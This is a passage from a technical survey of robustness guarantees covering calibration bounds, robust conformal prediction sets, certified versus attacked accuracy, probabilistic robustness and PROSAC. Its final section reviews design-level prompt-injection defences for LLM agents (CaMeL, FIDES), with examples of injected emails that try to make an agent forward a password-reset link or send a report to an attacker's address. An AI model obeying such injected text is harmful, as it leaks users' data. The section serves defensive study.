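A certificate for a label proves only that the label keeps the highest confidence under every change within the budget. Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives the correct one 95% confidence, and a verifier certifies that label. An attacker may still be able to lower its confidence to just over 10%, with the other nine labels slightly lower. If the top label is wrong, an attacker may be able to raise its confidence to almost 100%. Such a proof doesn't protect a lender who prices loans by confidence, or a car that slows down when confidence is low. Developers can instead prove bounds on the confidence itself. They can also replace the single label with a prediction set, a set of labels built to contain the correct one with a chosen probability.

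### Bounds on the worst calibration error

Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, can bound confidence as well as labels. The developer averages the confidence scores over the copies instead of counting votes. Let $z$ be this average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues proved that no change with an $\ell_2$ size up to $R$ can move the average outside the range from

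$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(z) - R/\sigma\big) \quad\text{to}\quad \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(z) + R/\sigma\big)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 0.25$, a confidence of 90% stays between 78% and 96%.

Emde and colleagues use such ranges to bound the calibration of a whole set of predictions. They include only predictions whose label also has a certificate, so the attacker can't change which ones are correct. The Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome) is then highest when each correct prediction has its lowest possible confidence $l_n$ and each wrong one its highest, $u_n$:

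$$\text{worst Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{correct}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\Big]$$

The table applies this to three invented predictions, with ranges from the formula above.

| Prediction | Confidence | Proved range | Worst for the Brier score | Worst for the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, correct | 90% | 78% to 96% | 78% | 80% |
| Second, correct | 70% | 51% to 85% | 51% | 51% |
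| Third, wrong | 62% | 42% to 79% | 79% | 79% |

The Brier score is 0.161 without an attack and at most 0.304 under attack. Finding this maximum requires no search because each prediction contributes to the score separately.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to bound because gaps in opposite directions cancel within a bin. With bins 20 points wide, the ECE in the example is 14% before the attack and 35.3% at the confidences that are worst for the Brier score. At those confidences, the first and third predictions share the bin from 60% to 80%, where the underconfidence of one offsets the overconfidence of the other. If the attacker raises the first prediction's confidence to 80%, that prediction moves into the next bin, no gaps cancel, and the ECE rises to 49.3%.

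The attacker must therefore choose both a bin and a confidence for every prediction. With 2,000 predictions and ten bins, there are up to $10^{2000}$ ways to assign the predictions to bins. Emde and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer program, which combines yes-or-no variables (whether a prediction is in a bin) with continuous ones (its confidence in that bin). Each prediction must be in exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both the bin and the proved range. They solve the program with ADMM, which alternates between updating the assignments and the confidences and finishes within minutes.

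ADMM reliably finds the maximum of simpler, convex problems, but it isn't guaranteed to find it here. Every combination it returns is within the allowed ranges, so the ECE could reach the resulting value. A higher value may also be possible, in which case the result is not an upper bound. Emde and colleagues therefore call their result an approximate certificate. When they instead used gradient ascent on a smoothed version of the ECE, they got values up to about 20 points lower than with ADMM. To reduce the risk of missing the maximum, they ran ADMM with 16 different settings for their main comparison and reported the highest result.

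A strict bound on the ECE requires no search. Gaps between confidence and outcome can cancel within a bin but can't grow, so the ECE can't exceed the average gap, which is at most (22 + 49 + 79)/3 = 50% in the example. The average gap can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. The last column of the next table gives the strict bounds that follow from the certified Brier scores Emde and colleagues report for adversarially trained, smoothed CIFAR-10 models.

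| Radius | Certified accuracy | Highest ECE found by the search | Certified Brier score | Strict bound on the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% to 86% | 10.9% | 0.087 | 29.5% |
| 0.20 | 74% to 78% | 27.8% | 0.109 | 33.1% |
| 0.50 | 56% to 59% | 49.3% | 0.289 | 53.7% |
| 1.00 | 35% to 38% | 56.4% | 0.363 | 60.2% |

Each entry for the ECE and the Brier score is the best among several models with similar certified accuracy, so the two columns may describe different models. At radii of 0.2 and above, the strict bound is only about four to five points higher than the search result, so it seems the better figure to report. At radius 0.05, the strict bound is nearly three times the search result, and the search result is more informative as an estimate.

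Both kinds of figure are high. At radius 0.5, an average confidence error of about 50 points cannot be ruled out. The actual error may be much smaller, because an attacker may be unable to push every prediction to the end of its range. Training on images attacked to worsen calibration lowered the search result at radius 1 from 56.4% to 47.1% without reducing certified accuracy. On ImageNet, the same training made a difference of only one or two points.

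The bounds also leave out images whose labels have no certificate. On those images, confidence and outcome can differ by up to 100 percentage points. If 60% of the images have certificates and the strict bound for them is 30%, the bound for the whole test set is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 100% = 58%.

A bound for one test set also doesn't carry over to future inputs unless it allows for sampling error. This allowance can be large even without an attack. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) needed about ten million samples to guarantee an estimate of a classifier's calibration error to within about two percentage points.

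### CalCErt and the gaps in its proof

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a bound that needs neither smoothing nor retraining. They sort a model's predictions on clean validation images into bins by confidence and bound the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. For bin $k$ and any change with an $\ell_2$ size up to $R$, the bound is

$$\text{Cal}_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}} + L_k R$$

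The first term is the gap on clean images. The second allows for chance in a sample of $m_k$ images, with $\alpha$ set to 5%. The third allows for the attack. $L_k$ is the steepest slope of the confidence at any image in the bin, so $L_kR$ is the most the confidence can move if the slope gets no steeper nearby. The bound applies only to images whose confidence is far enough from the edges of the bin that this movement can't take it outside the bin.

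Tests of the bound covered 11 medical image tasks, including blood cells, skin lesions and retinal scans, and used a radius of 0.1, four standard attacks and random noise. When the validation and test images came from matching sources, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins for vision transformers and in 95% to 99% for a ResNet-18. On three organ datasets whose test images differ from the training images, it held in only 23% to 57% of bins for the ResNet-18. It held more often for the vision transformers on those datasets, often in 60% or more of bins and at best in 93%.

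For comparison, Fillioux and colleagues measured the calibration error under attack on the validation images and used it as the limit for the test images. This limit held in fewer than half of the bins. It is a weak baseline because it has no safety margin, so the test error will exceed it by chance about half of the time. CalCErt's margin is wide, and on matched data its bound differed from the measured error by an average of 32 to 50 points for the two smaller transformers. None of the attacks targeted calibration, so the error could exceed the bound in more bins under a stronger test.

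The proof has two gaps that good test results can't close. First, $L_k$ should be a true Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope anywhere within the budget. Fillioux and colleagues instead use the length of the gradient at the original image, which they describe as a first-order approximation. When a model is very confident, the slope at one point is a poor guide to the slope nearby. Suppose the confidence in the top of two labels is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, with $s = 6 - 60t$ after a change of size $t$. At the original image, the confidence is 99.8% and the slope is 0.148, so the formula gives a maximum drop of 1.5 points at $R = 0.1$, but the confidence can actually fall to 50%. Taking the steepest slope among all images in a bin makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Gradient masking, which hides the slope, would also make this bound look better.

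The other gap is in the sampling term. It is supposed to limit the difference between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack, but the inequality behind it covers only chance differences between samples from the same source. The term shrinks from 4.3 points with 1,000 images in a bin to 0.14 points with a million, while an attack that changes a fifth of the correct labels lowers accuracy by 20 points however many images there are. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee accuracy under attack, but the bound on calibration depends on such a guarantee.

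A developer could close both gaps by using proven Lipschitz bounds and counting only images with certified labels, though proven bounds for large networks are usually very loose or too slow to compute. Until someone does this, CalCErt provides an uncertified safety margin that mostly held in tests on matched data.

### How split conformal prediction works

A larger prediction set indicates more uncertainty. A doctor who gets the set "mole, melanoma" knows to look more closely than one who gets "mole" alone. Split conformal prediction builds such sets from any classifier's scores so that they contain the right label with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The example below aims for 80% coverage with nine calibration images.

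1. Take labelled images that the developers did not use for training.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The nine scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. For $n$ images and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, multiply $n+1$ by $1-\alpha$, round up, and use the score in that place as the threshold. Here that is the eighth score, 0.60.
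4. For a new image, include every label with a score up to the threshold, which here means every label with a probability of at least 40%.

If the model gives a new image 52% for mole, 41% for melanoma and 7% for wart, the set contains mole and melanoma.

If the new image and the nine calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely, the score of the new image's correct label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the joint ranking. In eight cases out of ten, it is no higher than the eighth calibration score, so the set contains the correct label. This holds even if the model is badly calibrated, because the argument requires only exchangeability.

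Coverage is an average over images and over calibration sets. Prediction sets with 90% coverage could miss every melanoma if melanomas make up less than 10% of cases. Coverage typically varies from one calibration set to another by about 12 percentage points with nine calibration images and by about one point with 1,000.

An attack breaks exchangeability because the attacker changes the new image but not the calibration images. If the lesion in the example is a melanoma, the attacker only has to lower melanoma's probability from 41% to 39% to remove it from the set. The top label is still "mole", so a certificate for that label wouldn't help, and the smaller set makes the system look more certain.

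Attackers can also make the prediction sets too large to be useful. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes the model score as many wrong labels as possible above the correct one. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold or the target coverage. The paper's defence is to train the model on images attacked in this way, which makes the sets smaller in tests but doesn't prove that they keep their coverage.

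### Enlarging the sets to survive an attack

Most repairs with a proof raise the threshold by the most that an attacker can raise any label's score. If that limit is 0.10, the developer raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70. A correct label that was in the set before the attack then stays in it, so coverage is at least what it was on clean images. The drawback is that the set now includes every label with a probability of at least 30%, even when the image has not been attacked. A method with a loose bound has to raise the threshold so far that the sets contain every label, which makes them uninformative despite their perfect coverage.

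Gendler and colleagues (2022) were the first to get the bound from randomized smoothing. They averaged each label's score over noisy copies and applied $\Phi^{-1}$ to the average. A change of $\ell_2$ size up to ε can move the result by at most ε/σ, so they raised the threshold by that amount. But the proof requires the exact average, which a developer can only estimate from a limited number of copies. The sets worked well in tests but lacked the guarantee that Gendler and colleagues claimed.

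Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, repaired the proof by allowing for the error in the estimates. With $N$ copies and a chance $\beta$ of exceeding the allowance, it is

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \beta}{2N}}$$

They apply this allowance once to the clean image and once to the attacked one, and raise the target coverage by $2\beta$ to account for cases where the allowance is too small. The table shows the effect on a clean threshold of 0.60 when ε/σ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1%, leaving out the slight rise from the higher target.

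| Noisy copies per image | New threshold | Average probability a label needs to enter the set |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 0.774 | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.807 | 19.3% |
| 256 | 0.974 | 2.6% |

With 256 copies, a clean threshold of 0.64 would already put every label into every set. Yan and colleagues found that the corrected method alone often returned every label, a criticism that *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) also makes. They therefore transformed the scores after training, or changed the training itself, so that fewer labels would score just above the threshold. This made the sets up to 4.36 times smaller on CIFAR-10, 5.46 times on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 times on ImageNet. If the original sets contained every label, the new ones had about 2 of 10, 18 of 100 and 59 of 1,000 labels.

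Later methods make better use of the noisy copies. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) presents CAS, which uses the distribution of the scores over the copies as well as their average. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) presents BinCP, which uses a quantile of the scores. With about 200 copies, BinCP produces sets as small as those CAS produces with about 10,000.

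### Bounds from the network itself

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* uses a verifier instead of smoothing to bound how far an attack can move each score. The method works for any norm that the verifier supports, including $\ell_\infty$, and has no sampling error. The developer can run the verifier on every new image, or run it once on the calibration images and set a higher threshold, in which case new images need no extra computation. But the method only works on networks the verifier can handle, which are small and medium-sized. As with other verifier results, the guarantee holds for exact arithmetic.

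Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, build the bound into the network instead, by giving it a Lipschitz constant of 1. A label's score is 1 − sigmoid(output/$T$), where $T$ is a constant. A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a change of size ε in the image moves the score by at most ε/(4$T$). With $T = 0.05$ and ε = 0.02, the threshold rises by 0.1. The method needs one pass through the network per image and no verifier.

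On ImageNet, with a target of 90% and a budget of 0.02, their sets contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average and took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds, though Massena and colleagues gave it only 1,024 noisy copies, far fewer than it needs to produce small sets. A set of 111 labels is still of limited use, and it protects against only very small changes. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a budget of 0.02 lets an attacker shift every colour value by 0.013/255, less than an ordinary image file can record. Actual coverage on clean images was 97.4%, and the excess over the 90% target reflects the room the method leaves for an attack.

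Another way to keep prediction sets small is to leave the ordinary sets unchanged and prove how much coverage an attack can remove. Massena and colleagues take a set of labelled images and count those whose correct label stays in the ordinary set even at its worst possible score. If 4,100 of 5,000 images pass at some attack budget, the observed worst-case coverage is 82%. After a correction for chance, the guaranteed value is about 79%, with at most a 0.01% chance that the guarantee is wrong at any budget. These images must be separate from the calibration set. Massena and colleagues found that Gendler and colleagues' proof of a similar bound is invalid because it reuses the calibration images.

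### One noisy copy per image

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, removed most of the cost of smoothing by bounding the coverage instead of the scores. They add noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image, and then run ordinary conformal prediction. If the coverage on clean images is $1-\alpha'$, an attack with an $\ell_2$ size up to $r$ can't reduce it below

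$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha') - r/\sigma\big)$$

To guarantee 90% coverage when $r/\sigma = 0.5$, the developer calibrates to 96.3%. The chance of coverage varies between images, but the bound is a convex function of that chance, so its average over the images is at least its value at the average chance. The guarantee therefore holds on average.

The sets were about as large as those of BinCP with 64 to 128 copies. With a large denoiser and classifier, processing 5,000 ImageNet images took under three minutes, compared with almost six hours for BinCP with 128 copies. On CIFAR-10, the sets were smaller than those from verifiers and Lipschitz networks at the very small budgets those methods can handle. BinCP is still better for a developer who has the compute for many copies, since its sets also vary less between runs.

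The single-copy method needs less computation than earlier methods, but its guarantee is weaker. Earlier methods ensure that if the set for the clean image contains the right label, so does the set for the attacked image, while the single-copy method ensures this only on average over the random noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that an attacker can break the coverage if the noise is fixed, so a deployed system has to draw new noise for every input and keep it secret. Even then, an attacker who can resubmit an image gets a new draw each time.

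The method also extends to conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of the share of sets that miss the right label. In street scenes, Zargarbashi and colleagues marked the area where a pedestrian might be, allowing at most 15% of pedestrian pixels to be left unmarked on average. Protecting against changes up to 0.06 increased the marked area from 19% to 25% of the image, although pedestrians filled less than 2% of it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the usual robust version of risk control needs the worst-case loss for every calibration image, and finding that loss is itself a certification problem.

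### Calibrating on attacked images

A developer can also attack the calibration images and set the threshold from the resulting scores. If the real attacker uses the same attack at the same strength, the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable again and the coverage guarantee holds. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies what happens when the strengths differ. Coverage rises with the strength used in calibration and falls with the strength of the real attack. With a suitable calibration strength, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% in tests over a range of attack strengths. Adversarial training made the prediction sets much smaller.

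The theory relies on approximations for small changes and assumes that the attack follows the gradient, so it gives no worst-case guarantee. The experiments used only the one-step fast gradient sign method for both calibration and testing, so the coverage could still fail under stronger attacks. A developer who calibrates on attacked images should test the prediction sets with attacks other than the one used in calibration.

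Qian and Xing also report that the smoothed sets of Gendler and colleagues lost their coverage on CIFAR-100 under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255. Such an attack can have an $\ell_2$ size of up to 1.74, while work on smoothing commonly uses budgets of 0.25 or 0.5. The result therefore doesn't contradict a proof for those smaller budgets.

Some systems can calculate their scores using only features that the attacker can't change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) does this for network traffic, where an attacker controls some features of a connection but not others. The attack then doesn't change the scores, so the ordinary guarantee holds without larger sets. This requires knowing which features the attacker controls, and the remaining features have to be informative enough. It isn't an option for photographs, where the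 attacker can change any pixel.

### Which sets have a proof

| Method | Basis for the coverage under attack | Set size | Cost per new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed scores, original version | Tests only, since the proof assumes exact averages | Much larger than ordinary sets | One pass per noisy copy |
| Smoothed scores, corrected and reshaped | Proof for $\ell_2$ changes | At best about 2 of 10, 18 of 100 or 59 of 1,000 labels | One pass per noisy copy |
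| Verifier | Proof for any norm the verifier supports | Larger than with Lipschitz networks in the tests by Massena and colleagues | One verifier run, or none after robust calibration |
| Lipschitz network | Proof for $\ell_2$ changes | 111 of 1,000 labels at a budget of 0.02 | One pass |
| Single noisy copy | Proof for the average over fresh noise | Similar to BinCP with 64 to 128 copies | One pass |
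| Calibration on attacked images | Tests with one-step attacks | Smaller after adversarial training | One pass |

The set sizes come from different models and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. All the proofs assume that the clean versions of new images come from the same source as the calibration images. If a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, the guarantee no longer holds, even without an attacker.

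A set that contains every label always has perfect coverage, so a report has to include set sizes next to coverage, on both clean and attacked images. The average size alone isn't enough. Zargarbashi and colleagues give the example of a system that returns a single label for half of the images and all 1,000 for the rest. Its sets average about 500 labels, but it is more useful than a system that always returns 100. They also report the share of sets with at most five labels, which is probably more useful than the average to a doctor or a reviewer.

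## Guarantees and attack tests compared

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The clearest way to compare proofs with attacks is therefore to apply both to the same network. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) did this on CIFAR-10 for versions of a seven-layer network, common in research on certified training, that were trained with many different methods.

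### One network, three figures

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0% | up to 72 points |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28 points |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 points |
| 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% | up to 42 points |
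| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 0.61 points |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 0.20 points |

EDAC is a strong form of adversarial training. IBP trains only on interval bounds, and MTL-IBP mixes bounds with attacks. With ordinary training, the same network classifies 91.27% of clean images correctly.

The undecided images are those that survived the attacks but have no proof. Their share has two parts:

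$$\text{attacked} - \text{certified} = \underbrace{(\text{attacked} - \text{true})}_{\text{attacks not found}} + \underbrace{(\text{true} - \text{certified})}_{\text{proofs not found}}$$

For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the gap is 328 of the 10,000 test images. Nobody knows how many of them are vulnerable, but the verifier would resolve every case given unlimited time.

The certified accuracy of "about 0%" is a rough estimate. Mao and colleagues tried to certify only the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and failed on all ten. If those ten are typical, the result is compatible with a certified accuracy of up to 26%.

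It also doesn't mean that the EDAC networks are fragile. Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have tiny margins, while a network can be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. Missing proofs probably account for most of the EDAC networks' gap, because years of new attacks have lowered the scores of well-tested adversarially trained networks by only a few points.

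The certifiable networks give some evidence of how often the attacks miss a successful change. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy for a network of the same design at 8/255. AutoAttack therefore missed a successful change on at most 0.85% of the images.

An attack test may miss more adversarial examples on adversarially trained networks. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of neurons that switch on or off when an image of a handwritten digit changes slightly. The share was about three times as high after EDAC, an adversarial training method, as after IBP, a certified training method. More switching makes the loss less smooth, so both gradient attacks and proofs become harder.

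### What a provable network costs

At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network's accuracy is lower than the EDAC network's by 24.7 points on clean images and 6.5 points under attack, but 35.41% of the images have a proof. At 2/255, the gaps are 10.4 and 4.7 points, and 64.41% of the images have a proof.

The loss in robustness from certified training depends on the baseline. At 8/255, the same network with plain PGD training scored 35.93% under attack, slightly below MTL-IBP. Someone who compared only these two would conclude that certified training loses no robustness. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) also found that adversarial training did better on CIFAR-10 at every budget except 8/255, where certified training had a slightly lower robust error.

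The difference is larger between the best models of each kind. The table compares the leader on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for accuracy under attack, with SortNet, which has the highest certified accuracy of the models compared in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Both figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| | Clean accuracy | True robust accuracy on the test set |
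|---|---|---|
| RobustBench leader | 93.6% | At most 75.28% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | At least 40.39% |

A developer who picks SortNet gives up 38.8 points of clean accuracy. Part of that difference comes from network size and training data, so the 24.7-point difference for the seven-layer network is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to provability itself.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attackers strike. Let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs they alter, chosen at random, and $t$ the true robust accuracy of the EDAC network. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network is sure to make fewer errors overall if

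$$(1-\alpha)\,54.28 + \alpha\,35.41 \;>\; (1-\alpha)\,78.95 + \alpha\,t$$

In the worst case, someone would later find an attack that works on every image, so $t = 0$. The inequality would then require $\alpha$ to exceed 41%, so the EDAC network would still make fewer errors if attackers altered less than 41% of inputs. At 2/255, the threshold is 14%.

Those thresholds treat all errors as equally harmful. If an error under attack is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold at 8/255 falls from 41% to 0.7%. But if $t$ is really 42.48%, as the attacks suggest, the EDAC network is better at any $\alpha$ and any ratio of harms. A provable network protects against attacks that nobody has found yet, but at 8/255 it gives up a lot of accuracy to do so.

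For small $\ell_2$ budgets, guarantees reduce accuracy less. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which limits how fast the scores can change. Its best CIFAR-10 network, trained with extra synthetic images, has 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. But this radius lets an attacker shift every colour value by only 0.65/255, and at three times the radius certified accuracy is 55.8%.

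On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for each of two radii. The network for radius 36/255 has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy, while the one for radius 1 has 41.0% and 22.4%. A developer who wants the larger radius loses another 16 points of clean accuracy.

Combining several provable networks may not recover much. Mao and colleagues trained six such networks on handwritten digits and found 452 of 10,000 images that none of the six could certify. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been almost no such images.

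### The case for each kind of evidence

The main argument for a guarantee is that it lasts. If the proof is sound and applies to the deployed code, no later attack within the budget can overturn it. Accuracy measured under attack, however, can drop to near zero when someone writes a better attack, as has happened to many published defences.

A certificate can also protect an individual decision, which no attack test can do. Suppose a system receives an image and certifies its label for the attacker's full budget. The system then gives the same label to every image within that budget of the received one, including the original image the attacker started from, so the attack hasn't changed the label. The system can act on the images it certifies and pass the rest to a person.

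The usual reply is that real attackers don't stay within the budget. They use stickers, crops and new camera angles, and a change larger than the budget can produce a wrong label that is certified. Training for one kind of change also doesn't reliably help with others. Mao and colleagues tested certified training on images of digits with 15 kinds of corruption. It helped with many of them, but when the brightness changed, the network did worse than one trained in the ordinary way.

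This reply is strong for photographs, where the perturbation limit of 8/255 is convenient for research but doesn't describe what any attacker can do. It is much weaker where the inputs have physical limits. The networks in the aircraft collision avoidance benchmark take a few measurements, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and a verifier can check whole ranges of these values.

Attack tests have the advantage of working on almost any system. Testers can attack a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters, photograph a sticker from a moving car, or send emails to a complete product with its filters and human reviewers. A proof about one network does not cover anything outside that network, such as the filters and reviewers.

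A system can do well on an attack test just because the attackers were unskilled. Testers can reduce this problem with adaptive attacks and positive controls, but they can't remove it. The argument that proofs don't scale to large networks is also becoming weaker, since Hu and colleagues' networks are larger than many language models were a few years ago. But their design avoids attention layers, so it doesn't carry over to today's language models.

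For most image classifiers on the open internet, a well-run attack test with realistic changes is more informative than a proof. Proofs are worthwhile mainly for small networks with bounded inputs and for systems that can hand uncertified cases to a person.

### Probabilistic robustness

A third option is to estimate how often random changes cause trouble. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the probabilistic robustness of an input $x$ as the chance that a random change leaves the model's label as it was. With $h$ for the classifier, $\gamma$ for the largest allowed change and $r$ for the distribution of changed inputs within that distance,

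$$\text{PR}(x,\gamma) = \mathbb{P}_{x' \sim r(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,h(x') = h(x)\,\big]$$

Averaged over the inputs the system receives, this score is one minus the error under random perturbation, except that it compares the model's label for the perturbed input with its label for the original input instead of the correct label. A model that labels every image "cat" therefore scores 100%. A report should count correct labels instead, or give clean accuracy next to the score.

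The simplest way to estimate the failure rate for an image is to draw random changes to it and count how many alter the label. By the rule of three, about 3,000 draws without a failure put the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This method takes too long for much rarer failures, since estimating a rate of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million draws.

Several of the 15 papers that Zhao reviews use a faster method called multi-level splitting. It uses the margin, the score of the model's original label minus the highest other score, and works as follows:

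1. Draw 1,000 random changes and compute the margin for each.
2. Keep the 100 with the lowest margins, and use the highest margin among them as a threshold.
3. Copy these 100 until there are 1,000 again, and move each copy at random without letting its margin rise above the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero, where the label changes.
5. Multiply the shares kept in each round.

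If it takes six rounds at 10% each, the failure rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. This can take tens of thousands of network runs instead of 100 million, provided the copies spread out well. If they stay bunched together, the method can miss a whole region of failures. Other methods compute a bound on the failure rate directly from the network's parameters.

Zhao argues that worst-case figures belong to security, while probabilistic ones suit safety and reliability, where engineers need to keep a risk below an acceptable level rather than eliminate it. This is right for a system without an attacker, because engineers can use a failure rate directly in a reliability calculation. For example, if a camera takes 30 pictures a second with independent noise, and a model misreads one noisy picture in a million, the system will produce an error about every nine hours. Engineers can't calculate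 that interval from the worst-case figure.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed distribution. Uniform noise on every pixel is a poor model of rain, so engineers need measurements of the disturbances the system will encounter. Zhao also notes that no standard benchmark for probabilistic robustness exists yet.

Probabilistic robustness is close to irrelevant against an attacker, who searches for harmful changes instead of drawing them at random. Improving it may not make the model harder to attack either. Training on randomly altered images raises probabilistic robustness but, according to Zhao, does little or nothing against worst-case attacks.

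### PROSAC

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "certify" for a different kind of claim. It tests whether one particular attack succeeds on less than a chosen share of inputs, whatever settings the attacker uses, such as the number of steps and the step size of projected gradient descent.

For settings $\lambda$, the risk $R_\lambda$ is the chance that the model labels an ordinary input correctly and the attack then makes it err. The largest risk over all the settings is $R^*$. Feng and colleagues call a model $(\alpha,\zeta)$-safe if it passes a test with at most a chance $\zeta$ of passing when $R^*$ is above $\alpha$. (Here $\alpha$ is a limit on risk, not the share of inputs that attackers alter.) The test has three steps:

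1. Run the attack with each setting on $n$ labelled images that the developers didn't use for training.
2. For each setting, compute a p-value, which limits the chance of seeing so few successes if the risk were above $\alpha$.
3. Take the largest p-value, and declare the model safe if it is at most $\zeta$.

With the chosen values of $\alpha = 10\%$, $\zeta = 5\%$ and 1,000 images, a model passes if no setting breaks more than 80 images. The limit is 100 images, and the margin of 20 allows for chance.

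Trying many settings doesn't require a stricter threshold. If the model is unsafe, at least one setting has a risk above $\alpha$. The p-value for that setting falls below 5% at most 5% of the time, and so does the largest p-value, because it is at least as large.

Running every setting is slow, so Feng and colleagues use Bayesian optimization, which predicts from earlier results which setting to try next. In a test with 100 combinations of settings, it gave a higher and therefore more cautious p-value than trying them all. But their proof for this shortcut requires a stricter threshold, and they give the size of the correction only up to an unknown constant. A tester who wants an exact 5% should run every setting.

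The guarantee covers sampling error and the choice of settings. It doesn't cover:

- Other attacks. A defence that masks its gradients could pass with projected gradient descent at every setting and fail against Square Attack.
- A larger budget, a different norm, or settings outside the finite list.
- Images that the model already gets wrong. A useless model with 8% clean accuracy can't have a risk above 8%, so it is below the 10% limit whatever the attack does.
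- False alarms. The test limits the chance of calling an unsafe model safe, but may well call a safe model unsafe.

PROSAC is best understood as a careful way to report an attack test. It replaces "the attack succeeded on 7% of our images" with a statement about future images from the same source. The attack test gives only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and PROSAC can't turn that into a lower limit.

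### Agents whose design limits the damage

Developers cannot yet prove how a language model will behave, but they can prove things about the software around it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes software of this kind, called CaMeL. CaMeL is designed on the assumption that injected text may completely fool the model that reads it, and it restricts what can happen next.

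CaMeL uses two language models. The first receives the user's request but none of the emails or web pages, and writes a short program of tool calls. The second reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

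Suppose a user asks the email agent for a summary of unread messages, and one message contains an instruction to forward a password-reset link. The program fetches the messages, summarizes them and displays the result. It has no step that sends anything, so the instruction cannot make it forward the link.

The guarantee is that untrusted text can't add tool calls to the program, and that no value reaches a tool unless the policy allows it. The text can still affect the values. If the user writes "send the report to the address in Bob's message", an attacker who controls the message can supply his own address. The program will then try to send him the report. Only a policy can stop it, such as one that limits recipients to people who already have access.

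On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Tasks are hardest for this design when the plan depends on what the agent reads. For example, the first model can't write the program for "do what the email from my manager asks" without seeing the email.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent plan step by step. FIDES labels all data by how trusted it is and who may read it. Once the planning model has read untrusted text, all its later decisions count as untrusted, and the policy can block consequential actions.

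To keep the planner usable, FIDES can store untrusted text in a variable that the planner doesn't see. A separate model can then answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether an invoice mentions a due date. FIDES prevents untrusted data from influencing the choice of certain actions and allows confidential data to go only to permitted readers. If a task requires the agent to take a consequential action based on untrusted text, FIDES has to refuse or ask the user.

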